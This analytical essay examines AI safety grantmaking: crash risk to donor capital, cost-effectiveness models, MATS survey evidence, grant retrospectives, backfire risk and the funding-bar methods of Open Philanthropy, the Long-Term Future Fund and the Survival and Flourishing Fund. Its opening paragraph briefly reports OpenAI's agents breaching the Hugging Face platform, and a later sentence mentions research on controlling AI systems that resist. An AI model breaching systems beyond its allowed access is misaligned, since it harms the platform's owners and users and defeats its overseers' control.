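A spending plan can also fail because the capital shrinks. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood's funder expects its next wave of money to come from AI wealth.

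In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude estimated 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, like the AI companies' staff and the OpenAI Foundation, are heavily exposed to AI.

A milder version happened in July 2026. Shares in semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value that month, according to the donation adviser Jack Lewars in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026). Anthropic still went public in November.

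A real crash would cut budgets by more than it cut wealth if it also led funders to expect AI to arrive later. Suppose a funder with $10 billion on a five-year spending plan loses 80% of its capital and switches to a 20-year plan. Its yearly budget falls 93%, from $2.3 billion to $160 million.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because funding may be worth much less after an AI crash. Lewars argues instead that a philanthropic dollar would be worth the most then, and recommends that donors diversify.

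If AI stalls, safety work becomes less urgent, but there is also much less money to pay for it. Under the halving rule, an 80% fall in the field's spending makes the marginal dollar worth five times as much, so the good done by a given piece of work would have to fall by more than 80% for money to be worth less overall. A stall might cause a drop that large for work that only helps if powerful AI arrives within two or three years. It seems less likely to do so for training researchers or building institutions, which would have more time to produce results.

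AI companies can also lose their value even if AI keeps advancing. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. In 2022, safety funding shrank just as AI was speeding up. The fall in Meta's shares and the collapse of FTX led Open Philanthropy to pause most new longtermist grants in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The disagreement affects what donors should hold. Suppose a small donor has $1 million and can keep it in AI shares or in cash. The shares have a 90% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of falling by 80%, and the rest of the field's funding moves with them. The shares would leave the donor with $1.82 million on average. But under the halving rule, a dollar does half as much good after the boom and five times as much after the crash. Measured by the good a dollar does today, the shares are worth $1 million and the cash $950,000.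 Cash is better if the chance of a crash is above 11%. If the chance stays at 10% but a crash also halves the value of safety work, the shares are worth $950,000 and the cash $700,000.

Many donors have made this choice without much diversification. Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, but so many held on that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted, according to Lewars. Holding the shares has been profitable so far. Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, a broad share portfolio would protect donors less than cash or government bonds.

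## Estimating what an AI safety grant achieves

However a funder sets its bar, it needs some idea of what each grant will achieve. For a grant that trains researchers, it can estimate how many trainees will go into safety research, subtract those who would have done so anyway, and multiply by the number of years each will spend in the field to get the extra researcher-years. It then adjusts for how much research the trainees will produce and guesses how far that research will lower the risk of catastrophe.

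The table does this for an invented $1 million training programme, using three sets of guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Share who go into safety research | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share who would have done so anyway | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Years each spends in the field | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Extra researcher-years | 4 | 30 | 200 |
| Output compared with an average researcher | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
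| Extra years of average research | 1 | 15 | 200 |
| Basis points of risk removed by 1,000 such years | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Basis points of risk removed by the grant | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 2 |
| Price per basis point | $10B | $67M | $500,000 |

The high estimate is 20,000 times the low one. Linch Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point. By that standard, the programme is a bargain in the high case and acceptable in the middle case, but costs a hundred times too much in the low case.

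The inputs are unlikely to all be low at once, so the realistic range is narrower. Suppose each input has a 10% chance of falling below its low value and a 10% chance of exceeding its high one, and that the inputs vary independently. The middle 80% of results still spans a factor of about 240. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much risk the research removes, which nobody has measured. But if a funder compares two programmes whose graduates would do similar research, the same guess about risk applies to both and cancels out.

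A funder couldn't learn how many trainees would have entered the field anyway from a survey of where they ended up. The survey would find 60% in safety research in all three columns, but the programme changed the careers of 5% of its trainees in the low case and 50% in the high case.

### Counting researcher-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and runs training programmes, commissioned a set of cost-effectiveness models. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and leave out its effect on risk, because estimating that would have required strong assumptions. One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less than one QARY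 a year, depending on who does it, when, and on what.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple case. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who would otherwise have had no effect on safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist with a 58-year career, so the expected benefit per student is 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. For all ten, that is 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

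The modellers then added more realistic assumptions, in stages, to their estimates for four student programmes. The Atlas Fellowship was a $9 million scheme for high-school students, built around a ten-day course. MLSS was the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, which it has since discontinued. The other two were a student group at a top university and stipends for undergraduates doing safety research. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each stage.

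| Programme | Costs and student numbers | Adding career prospects | Adding ability and research topic | Adding timing, productivity and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The estimate for stipends rose 32-fold over two stages and then fell 53-fold in the last one. A funder who stopped before the last stage would have had a very different idea of what $1 million buys. The programmes' ranking changed much less, and Atlas came last at every stage.

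The last stage matters so much because the modellers valued research 20% less for each year of delay. They reasoned that early researchers shape a young field, and that if a topic had started a year sooner, about 20% more people would now be working on it. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI might instead value research 20% more for each year of delay. For that person, 0.23 years of research in eight years' time is worth a full year today, so the two views differ about 26-fold on the value of that later research.

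The choice of research topic matters even more. The modellers said that switching between two plausible views of which topics help could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. Center staff and practitioners supplied most of the inputs after brief thought, and the organisers of Atlas were too busy to check theirs.

The Center also modelled events for working researchers. The best result was 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, for a $5,200 social at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Even if that estimate is right, a funder could hardly spend $1 million on such socials at the same rate of return, because few conferences are that large. The estimate is an average for one small event, but a funder setting a bar needs to know the return on the next event.

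These models are now three years old, and a funder who expects transformative AI by the early 2030s would discount student programmes more heavily than the Center did. At a discount rate of 30% a year, which the Center also thought plausible, one year of research today is worth about 17 years done eight years later. AI systems also do part of the research now, so a researcher-year is a less stable unit than it was in 2023.

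### What trainees would have done anyway

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, has published more about its graduates than most safety organisations. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and only 46% replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

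In the survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a blog post, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because "possibly" could mean almost any probability and people may be generous to a programme they enjoyed.

Asking people what they would have done otherwise gives a more useful answer. MATS asked its 63 scholars this in the winter of 2023–24 and let them give more than one answer. Of these scholars, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% that they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. For someone in the first group, MATS provided a mentor and perhaps improved their research, but it didn't add a researcher to the field.

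A newer survey from 2025 had 123 respondents. An unsigned analysis for MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger résumé. A stronger résumé may do little for the field, because if it wins someone a job that another good candidate would have taken, the field gains only the difference between what the two would achieve in it.

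### Looking back at past grants

Funders could also check how earlier grants turned out. An early attempt, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covered 23 grants made at least two years before. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, looked up each grantee online and compared the results with what the fund seemed to have expected.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
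| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. The upper figure matches the share of money that went to grants that met or beat expectations, but these were 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%. If the six grants with very little information also went well, the rate was 74%. That is possible, since some grantees Sempere followed up with had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

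Even a perfect count of successes wouldn't tell a funder how much its marginal grant achieves. One of the best results was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His nine videos over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at between 7 and 30 cents a view. But Sempere couldn't tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors, or changed their minds about anything important, and the value of the grant depends on that.

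Coefficient Giving has made far larger claims about its own record. In October 2025 it listed successes from ten years of grants, including two tests, Cybench and LAB-Bench, that measure whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both are now part of safety checks before models are released. Coefficient also supported Redwood Research's early work on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to resist, which the UK AI Security Institute has taken up. BlueDot Impact, another grantee, had trained more than 4,500 people.

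These are real achievements, but Coefficient chose them from a decade of grants for an article asking other donors to join in. A funder with 20 major successes among 500 grants could publish the same list whether the other 480 grants did a lot of good or none. A few successes could be valuable enough to justify all the spending, but Coefficient didn't estimate what its successes were worth or what would have happened without its money. Someone else might have built a similar cyberattack test a year later, in which case the grant made the test available one year sooner.

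The one error Coefficient admitted in the article was being slow to act on its view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was now catching up.

### Grants that may do harm

People disagree about whether some grants do any good at all, not just about how much. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had wealthy backers, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the relationship. It hoped to influence how a leading AI company handled safety.

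OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm and released ChatGPT, which intensified competition between AI companies. Critics think the grant gave money and credibility to a company that made the race more dangerous. Defenders can point to the board seat and to the safety research OpenAI did in those years. The money was probably too small to change OpenAI's course by itself, so the disagreement is mostly about the funder's relationship with OpenAI. The dispute remains unsettled nine years later because no one knows what OpenAI would have done with a different person on its board.

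Ordinary safety research can also backfire. Work that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which can attract investment and speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Training programmes can have a similar effect, because some graduates go on to make AI more capable. Including late replies, three of the 74 alumni in the 2024 MATS survey described their work that way. Another respondent said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

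If a grant has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 40% of what it would be if it were certain to help. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the expected value falls to 10%. So a modest change of opinion about the risk of backfire can cut a grant's expected value by three quarters, which would put many good grants below the funding bar.

A 2023 model of charitable projects by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, included the chance that a project backfires. Users gave a range for each uncertain input, and the software drew values from those ranges 150,000 times and averaged the results. For projects meant to reduce existential risk, the average kept switching between positive and negative from one run to the next when the model included a long future. This happened because a few draws in which humanity spreads through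 space for a very long time outweigh all the others, and in some of those draws the project causes extinction instead of preventing it. A one-in-a-million scenario turns up in only about one run in seven. Averaging billions of draws gives a stable result, but that result still depends on guessed inputs.

Under the model's default settings, a project costing more than $8 billion to prevent AI misalignment has a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 30% chance of being harmful. Sempere thought that $8 billion should be able to do better. Derek Shiller, who helped build the model, replied that money may not help much if alignment is very hard, and may not be needed if it is easy. He added that even if researchers found a technical solution, they would have to persuade AI companies and governments to adopt it. But he agreed that such a large sum might well have a higher chance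 of changing something, and also of making things worse. He advised putting very little trust in the default numbers, because the team had been unable to agree on them.

### Whether formal estimates are worth making

When Open Philanthropy reset its bar in early 2023, Karnofsky argued that formal estimates weren't yet reliable enough to act on and would take too long to improve. The models published later that year support his first point. If the result can depend on a thousandfold disagreement about research topics, a funder who already has a view about those topics won't learn much from the total.

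The best argument for making estimates anyway is that they show people what they disagree about. Two grantmakers who differ over a student programme might argue for hours about the quality of its students. If they wrote down their estimates, they might find that they agree about the students but disagree about whether research in 2034 will still matter. They could then discuss that disagreement, which also affects every other student programme they assess.

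Rethink Priorities (2026) now uses a successor to its 2023 model to allocate donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, pools donations and divides them among eight funds, including one that Longview runs for AI safety. For each of the eight, researchers estimate how much good the next dollar would do and how quickly that falls as more money arrives. They also account for the chance that grants have no effect or backfire. Where a fund can't supply data, they rely on existing research and expert opinion.

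Rethink Priorities defends this approach by arguing that people who don't use an explicit model still use an implicit one, and that there is little reason to think the implicit one is better. That seems right about consistency, since nobody can apply dozens of assumptions evenly to hundreds of grants from memory. The argument is less convincing about accuracy, because an experienced grantmaker may know things about an applicant's competence or honesty that are hard to put in a spreadsheet. Rethink Priorities also says that AI has made complex models much easier to build, which weakens Karnofsky's objection about time but doesn't help with inputs that nobody knows.

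### Learning from results

Critics of safety grantmakers argue that they can't get better at judging grants because they never find out whether they were right. A funder that pays for malaria nets can see whether malaria falls and learn over the years which ways of choosing grants work best. A safety funder is trying to prevent a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. Suppose its grants cut the annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. The chance of getting through ten years safely rises from 90.4% to 91.4%, so ten safe years would tell the funder almost nothing about its grants. Critics add that the results funders can see, such as papers and citations, may have little to do with safety, so years of experience might make grantmakers more confident but no more accurate.

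Funders can get feedback on the early steps of the estimate, such as whether trainees got jobs or whether a government used a test the funder paid for. The Center for AI Safety said it counted researcher-years partly because it is easier to check how many people a programme influenced than how much it reduced risk.

MATS shows how such feedback can change a decision. Its applicants used to take a standard coding test, and high scorers were more likely to get in. But across three cohorts, the scores had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows, according to an unsigned analysis of selection data for MATS (2026). The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. If mentors' ratings are a fair guide to research ability, MATS can now choose fellows better, even though nobody knows how much they will reduce the risk from AI.

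More funders could do this with little effort by writing down what they expect when they make a grant, then checking two years later. Sempere, working alone, reviewed 23 grants, mostly with quick searches, and was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar. Some of the fund's managers found the full version useful. Sempere kept most of it private, partly because a negative public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk.

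These checks do not test the last step of the estimate. A funder can learn that one programme produces twice as many researchers as another, but not whether their research makes a catastrophe less likely. The criticism is therefore strongest when funders compare different kinds of work, such as policy advocacy and technical research, that share no early result to count.

### How small a difference an estimate can detect

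Estimates are most useful when the gaps between programs are large. In the Center for AI Safety's final results, undergraduate stipends did about 70 times as much per dollar as the Atlas Fellowship. Most of the changes that the modellers tried, such as different costs or job prospects, moved the results by less than a factor of three, so that gap would probably survive. Stipends did only 2.4 times as much per dollar as the student group, and that gap is much less secure because it depends on how quickly research loses value with delay. The student group ranks first if the loss is very fast, since it includes PhD students who will produce research sooner, but ties for last if there is barely any loss.

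MATS has found something similar when selecting people. For its summer 2026 programme, it scored about 2,200 applicants and passed about 600 to mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. In the whole pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time, but among the 600 finalists this fell to 68%. The 82% overstates how well the scores predict mentors' choices, because low scorers never reached the mentors.

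Applications also only weakly predicted how well fellows did. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three earlier cohorts. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so applications may predict more across the whole pool. But the analysis concludes that finely ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

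In the $5 million example from earlier, the workshops, at 5 units per million, were just above the bar, and the second tranche of the training programme, at 3, was just below it. Suppose the funder's estimates are independent and about two thirds of them fall within a factor of three of the truth, which is optimistic for AI safety. The funder would then rank the security laboratory, at 12, above the newsletter, at 2, about 88% of the time. It would rank the workshops above the second tranche only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

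## Ranking grants and drawing the line

A grantmaker who can't estimate how much good two grants will do may still know which to fund if there is money for only one. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have all used such comparative judgements to set their funding bars, but they collect and combine the judgements differently.

### Open Philanthropy's tiers

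In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building while it worked out where to set a new funding bar. It kept making some urgent grants, mostly small ones that it expected to clear any new bar.

Open Philanthropy started with nearly all the grants it had made in those areas over the previous 18 months. The head of each team ranked that team's grants, using rough estimates and intuition. One grant was supposed to rank above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Holden Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads. He also included some grants from FTX's defunct funds, whose grantees might now need another funder.

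Taken literally, the pairwise rule favours large grants. A $5 million grant that yields 40 units of good beats a $100,000 grant that yields 1 unit, even though the small grant does more good per dollar (10 units per million, against 8). Karnofsky at first defended this because he expected the money saved by choosing the small grant to go to something much worse. He later decided that good per dollar was the better test, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it because their instructions were vague.

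Open Philanthropy then divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best. It added up what it would have spent by funding everything in the top two tiers, then the top three, and so on, and compared the totals with the yearly budget its capital could support. It decided to fund anything at least as good as tier 4. It would also fund tier 5 grants if they didn't take too long to investigate, on the understanding that it might stop funding such grants later.

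About 40% of the money it had granted over the 18 months would have cleared tier 4, and about 70% would have cleared tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new policy.

These are shares of dollars, so an applicant can learn little from them about the odds of getting a grant. A commenter counted 142 grants in the period, worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up $129 million of that. The grants that would now fail, which account for 45% of the dollars, could therefore be most of the ten largest or all 132 of the others.

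Karnofsky stressed that the 45% of grants that no longer qualified had not been bad grants. Other funding had disappeared and the field had grown, so more good projects were competing for Open Philanthropy's money. He expected its spending in these areas to stay flat or rise. If it stayed flat and only 55% of the old grants still qualified, the other 45% of the money would go to projects it hadn't been funding. Renewing the old grants would do as much good as before, but would now displace something better. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to end support for more grantees than usual and to give them time to plan.

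When asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky had no good answer, for much the same reason he had preferred a ranking to formal estimates. Under the halving rule, funding 55% of a fixed list would make the last dollar about 1.8 times as valuable, but nobody has checked whether that list followed the rule.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's scores

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and rated it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add ratings, and the fund made the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9, because donations had fallen while applications had become better and more numerous.

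The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explained to donors what their money would fund. Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linch Zhang randomly picked some from each range of the running total, and Zhang combined these applications into fictional examples.

| Raised for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund might add at this level |
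|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways advanced models can fail |
| $1M | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research area after an earlier grant produced little |
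| $10M | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers don't find particularly impactful |

With $1.2 million, the fund would make all the grants at the first two levels and $200,000 worth at the third. If it received $10 million, it might instead look for better projects itself or save some of the money.

Zhang also described a common type of application near the line, in which a recent graduate of a leading university wants to do independent research. The applicant shows some interest in the field and above-average ability, but the managers don't find the proposal compelling. Such applications typically scored between 2.0 and 2.5, so the fund would have accepted them in October 2022 and refused them two months later.

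The scores don't measure how much good a grant would do, so an application rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as valuable as one rated 2. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and rated the obvious cases less precisely. A donor could see from the examples what an extra million dollars would buy, but not how much less good it would do than the previous million.

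The Long-Term Future Fund published similar examples twice more. In November 2023, it described the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. A year later, *The Grant Decision Boundary* covered applications that had narrowly met or missed the fund's bar.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed the fund when they stepped down in 2026 because they believed donors had trusted them personally (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). Some of them still make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which uses the same scale with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3 (*Our grantmaking process*). The Transformative AI Fund began with a seed grant of about $1 million. It plans to report every quarter on what it funds and why (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

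### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders how much each successive dollar would be worth to an applicant. In the simplest version, a recommender sets the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. Software joins the two points with a straight line, which the recommender can bend. The software then allocates the recommender's money a little at a time, always to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most.

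Suppose a recommender has $1 million for two applicants, a laboratory and a policy institute. The marginal value of funding the laboratory starts at 12 units per million dollars and falls to zero once it has received $1.2 million. For the policy institute, the marginal value starts at 6 units per million dollars and falls to zero at $600,000.

| Money handed out | To the laboratory | To the institute | Value of the laboratory's next dollar | Value of the institute's next dollar |
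|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 12 | 6 |
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 | 6 | 6 |
| $1M | $800,000 | $200,000 | 4 | 4 |

The laboratory gets all the money until its next dollar is worth no more than the institute's first. The two then split the rest equally, because their marginal returns fall at the same rate. The bar is then 4 units per million, and the two grants yield 7.4 units, compared with 7 if the laboratory got the whole $1 million.

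An applicant gains by claiming that it could use more money. If the institute persuades the recommender that it could use $1.8 million, with its first dollar still worth 6, its line falls more gently. It then receives $300,000 instead of $200,000, although its work hasn't improved. A recommender who suspects exaggeration has to bend the curve or lower the upper limit.

The funder also draws curves for the recommenders, to decide how much money each should direct. Suppose that in the example the funder gives $500,000 each to the original recommender and a second one. The second recommender thinks the laboratory is useless but values the institute's first dollar at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling to zero at $1 million. The second recommender's money all goes to the institute, and the first one's all goes to the laboratory. The institute now gets $500,000, and would get it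 even if the first recommender thought its work was harmful.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system is designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. That year's list included $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although two recommenders publicly disowned the grant.

The 2025 round had six recommenders on its main track and three each on its freedom and fairness tracks. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom recommenders directed $1.56 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, while the main-track recommenders directed $46,000. The gap may exaggerate their disagreement, since a recommender has less reason to fund an organisation that others have already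 funded. To give the group's overall view some weight, the fund also uses a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. It directed about a tenth of the $34.3 million recommended in the round.

Nearly $10 million of that total was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if outside donors give too. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the ranking because the software counted the effect of the outside money. The boost is too large if those donors would otherwise have given to something just as good.

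Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that helped develop the software, now runs a similar system for other funders, called Lightcone Commons. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one gives $3 million in the round and another gives $1 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. This gives funders less reason to hold back in the hope that someone else will pay first. The platform has completed one round. Its evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders allocate through them.

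### Time, mistakes and visibility

Funders that make small grants have to read many applications for the money they give away. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth $9.1 million, or about 96 applications for every million dollars granted. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 12 recommenders directed about $31 million, an average of $2.6 million each, although the three on the fairness track together directed only $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes six to eight months, but most applicants who win one of its small early awards, called Speculation Grants, receive the money within a month of approval.

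Open Philanthropy set its new bar in about two months because it had already investigated the grants it was ranking. Its staff could then judge a new application by comparing it with a few tier 4 grants they knew well. This method suits a funder with a long record and stable staff, but works less well as the old grants become a poor guide to new ones.

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, which limited the damage one overexcited manager could do, provided that others also scored the application. But averaging also let one sceptic block a grant. If two managers rated an application 3 and another rated it 1, the average was 2.3, which fell short of a threshold of 2.5. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, the two supporters could have funded it anyway, but a single enthusiast could also have funded a grant that two sceptics opposed. That seems a reasonable risk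 when a bad grant merely wastes money, but averaging is safer if some grants do harm.

Karnofsky mostly deferred to the team heads when he merged their lists, so Open Philanthropy had less protection against a team head who overrated the whole team's work.

Applicants could learn most about the bar from the Long-Term Future Fund's examples, although the fund advised them not to tailor their proposals to the higher levels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the name and amount for most of its recommendations. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it also showed what lay just below its line by rerunning the recommenders' curves with larger budgets. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, or another $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger.

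Those lists are a poor guide to the next round, because the fund changes its recommenders each time and its budget is hard to predict. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, it gave $21 million in the first half of 2023 after estimating $10 million, and $34.9 million in 2025 after estimating $10–20 million. Every main round from late 2022 to 2025 exceeded its estimate, so applicants who relied on the estimates would have expected a higher bar than they faced.

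### Whether to publish the tiers

Karnofsky gave few public details about Open Philanthropy's bar, partly because "tier 4" was meaningful only to people who knew particular tier 4 grants. Commenters on the announcement argued about whether Open Philanthropy should publish the whole list.

One supporter of published tiers, who had links to the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, said that founders could find out what a project had to achieve to get funded in global health but not in biosecurity. They couldn't tell how much Open Philanthropy relied on expected results and how much on trust in the people involved, so they hesitated to start anything that would need its money. Published tiers could also help other donors find gaps. The same commenter had been able to criticise the Long-Term Future Fund for ignoring policy work only because the fund's grants were public, and that criticism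 led some other funders to look into the issue.

An opponent expected readers to treat a grant's tier as a grade for the organisation. An excellent organisation might receive a tier 5 grant because Open Philanthropy had already paid for its best work and was now considering an expansion. Different parts of one request could also fall into different tiers. Readers wouldn't see most of the information behind a ranking, and grantees would want explanations, which would take staff time.

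People from Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and another research group offered to have their tiers published, even if low. Another commenter jokingly offered the same for any future organisation they founded, "but only if the tier is pretty good". With voluntary disclosure, readers would see too many high tiers and overestimate the bar. It could also be slow, since Open Philanthropy might have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, and many would dispute their ranking before publication. A supporter replied that half a dozen examples would provide most of the benefit.

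Someone who had offered to have the Atlas Fellowship's tier made public withdrew the offer after deciding that people would misread the list, but still thought the fellowship should know its tier. Telling grantees privately seems the best compromise. A grantee who learns that its last grant was in tier 5 can start looking for other donors before its money runs out, and outsiders can't mistake the tier for a grade. Founders without a grant would still need something like the Long-Term Future Fund's fictional examples, which show where the line is without naming anyone.

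### Close calls and clear mistakes

One commenter suggested reading each tier as accurate to within one tier either way, because Open Philanthropy had compiled the list quickly. If so, a grant in tier 5 might belong in tier 4 or 6. Tier 5 held about 30% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted, so a large share of its funding depended on distinctions it could barely make. Its conditional policy for that tier was sensible, because when two grants are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm, and it isn't worth spending weeks to find out which is better.

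The Long-Term Future Fund's line was just as sensitive. Half a point on its ten-point scale separated a budget of $5 million from one of $7.5 million. A manager who scored alone and was half a point too harsh could therefore have turned down grants the fund meant to make.

A funder may still lose more from unlikely but large ranking mistakes than from close calls. In the $5 million example, the funder had about a 37% chance of ranking the training programme's second tranche above the workshops. That mistake would lose 2 units, so the expected loss was about 0.7 units. The funder had only about a 12% chance of ranking the newsletter above the security laboratory, but that mistake would lose 10 units, for an expected loss of about 1.2 units.

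The calculation assumes that estimates are equally noisy for every grant, though some hopeless applications are easy to recognise. But a funder that gives careful attention only to applications near the threshold, as the Long-Term Future Fund tended to, is unlikely to discover a good one that it dismissed on a first reading. It could estimate how often it makes this mistake by having a second person reread a random sample of the clear rejections.

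## Setting the bar when a few grants produce most of the impact

In the $5 million example, the best grant did six times as much good per dollar as the worst. If real grants differ by much more than that, a funder that wrongly rejects one application can lose most of the good it might have done.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each. Sixty achieve nothing, 30 yield 1 unit of good each, seven yield 10 each and three yield 100 each. The total is 400 units, and the best three grants account for 75% of it. The average grant yields 4 units, but 90 of the 100 yield less. If the funder missed one of the top three, it would lose 100 units, as much as the 37 smaller successes produced together.

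Statisticians call a spread like this heavy-tailed, and it makes a short track record hard to interpret. If each grant has a 3% chance of being one of the big successes, a funder that makes 23 grants has a 50% chance of seeing none. Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund covered 23 grants, so it provides little evidence of how often the fund funds a big success.

### Two kinds of heavy tail

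In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. About two thirds of grants might be within a factor of 10 of the median grant. Lognormal distributions tend to arise when a result is the product of many independent factors, as in the earlier estimate for a training programme.

In a Pareto distribution, the share of grants worth more than a given threshold falls as a power of that threshold. The exponent, called the tail index or α, also affects how fast returns fall as a budget grows. Raising the threshold tenfold leaves a hundredth as many grants above it if α is 2 and a tenth as many if α is 1, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, and the average value of a funder's grants tends to keep rising as it makes more of them.

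| How value is spread | Share of the total from the best 10% of grants | From the best 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, two thirds within a factor of 3 | 43% | 11% |
| Lognormal, two thirds within a factor of 10 | 85% | 49% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

These shares apply to very large portfolios. With only 100 grants, luck moves them a lot.

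### Evidence from other fields

In a 2013 analysis of 108 health interventions, Toby Ord found that the best produced about 60 times as much healthy life per dollar as the median, and about 15,000 times as much as the worst. Some of the spread in such figures comes from errors. In 2011, GiveWell found that mistakes in the underlying data had made one deworming treatment look about 100 times as cost-effective as it was.

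Scientific citations are also very uneven. The physicist Sidney Redner found that nearly half of the papers published in 1981 had no citations by 1997, while citation counts for the most cited papers followed a Pareto tail with an α of about 2. Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture capital funds, found that about 6% of those funds' investments from 1985 to 2014 produced about 60% of the returns.

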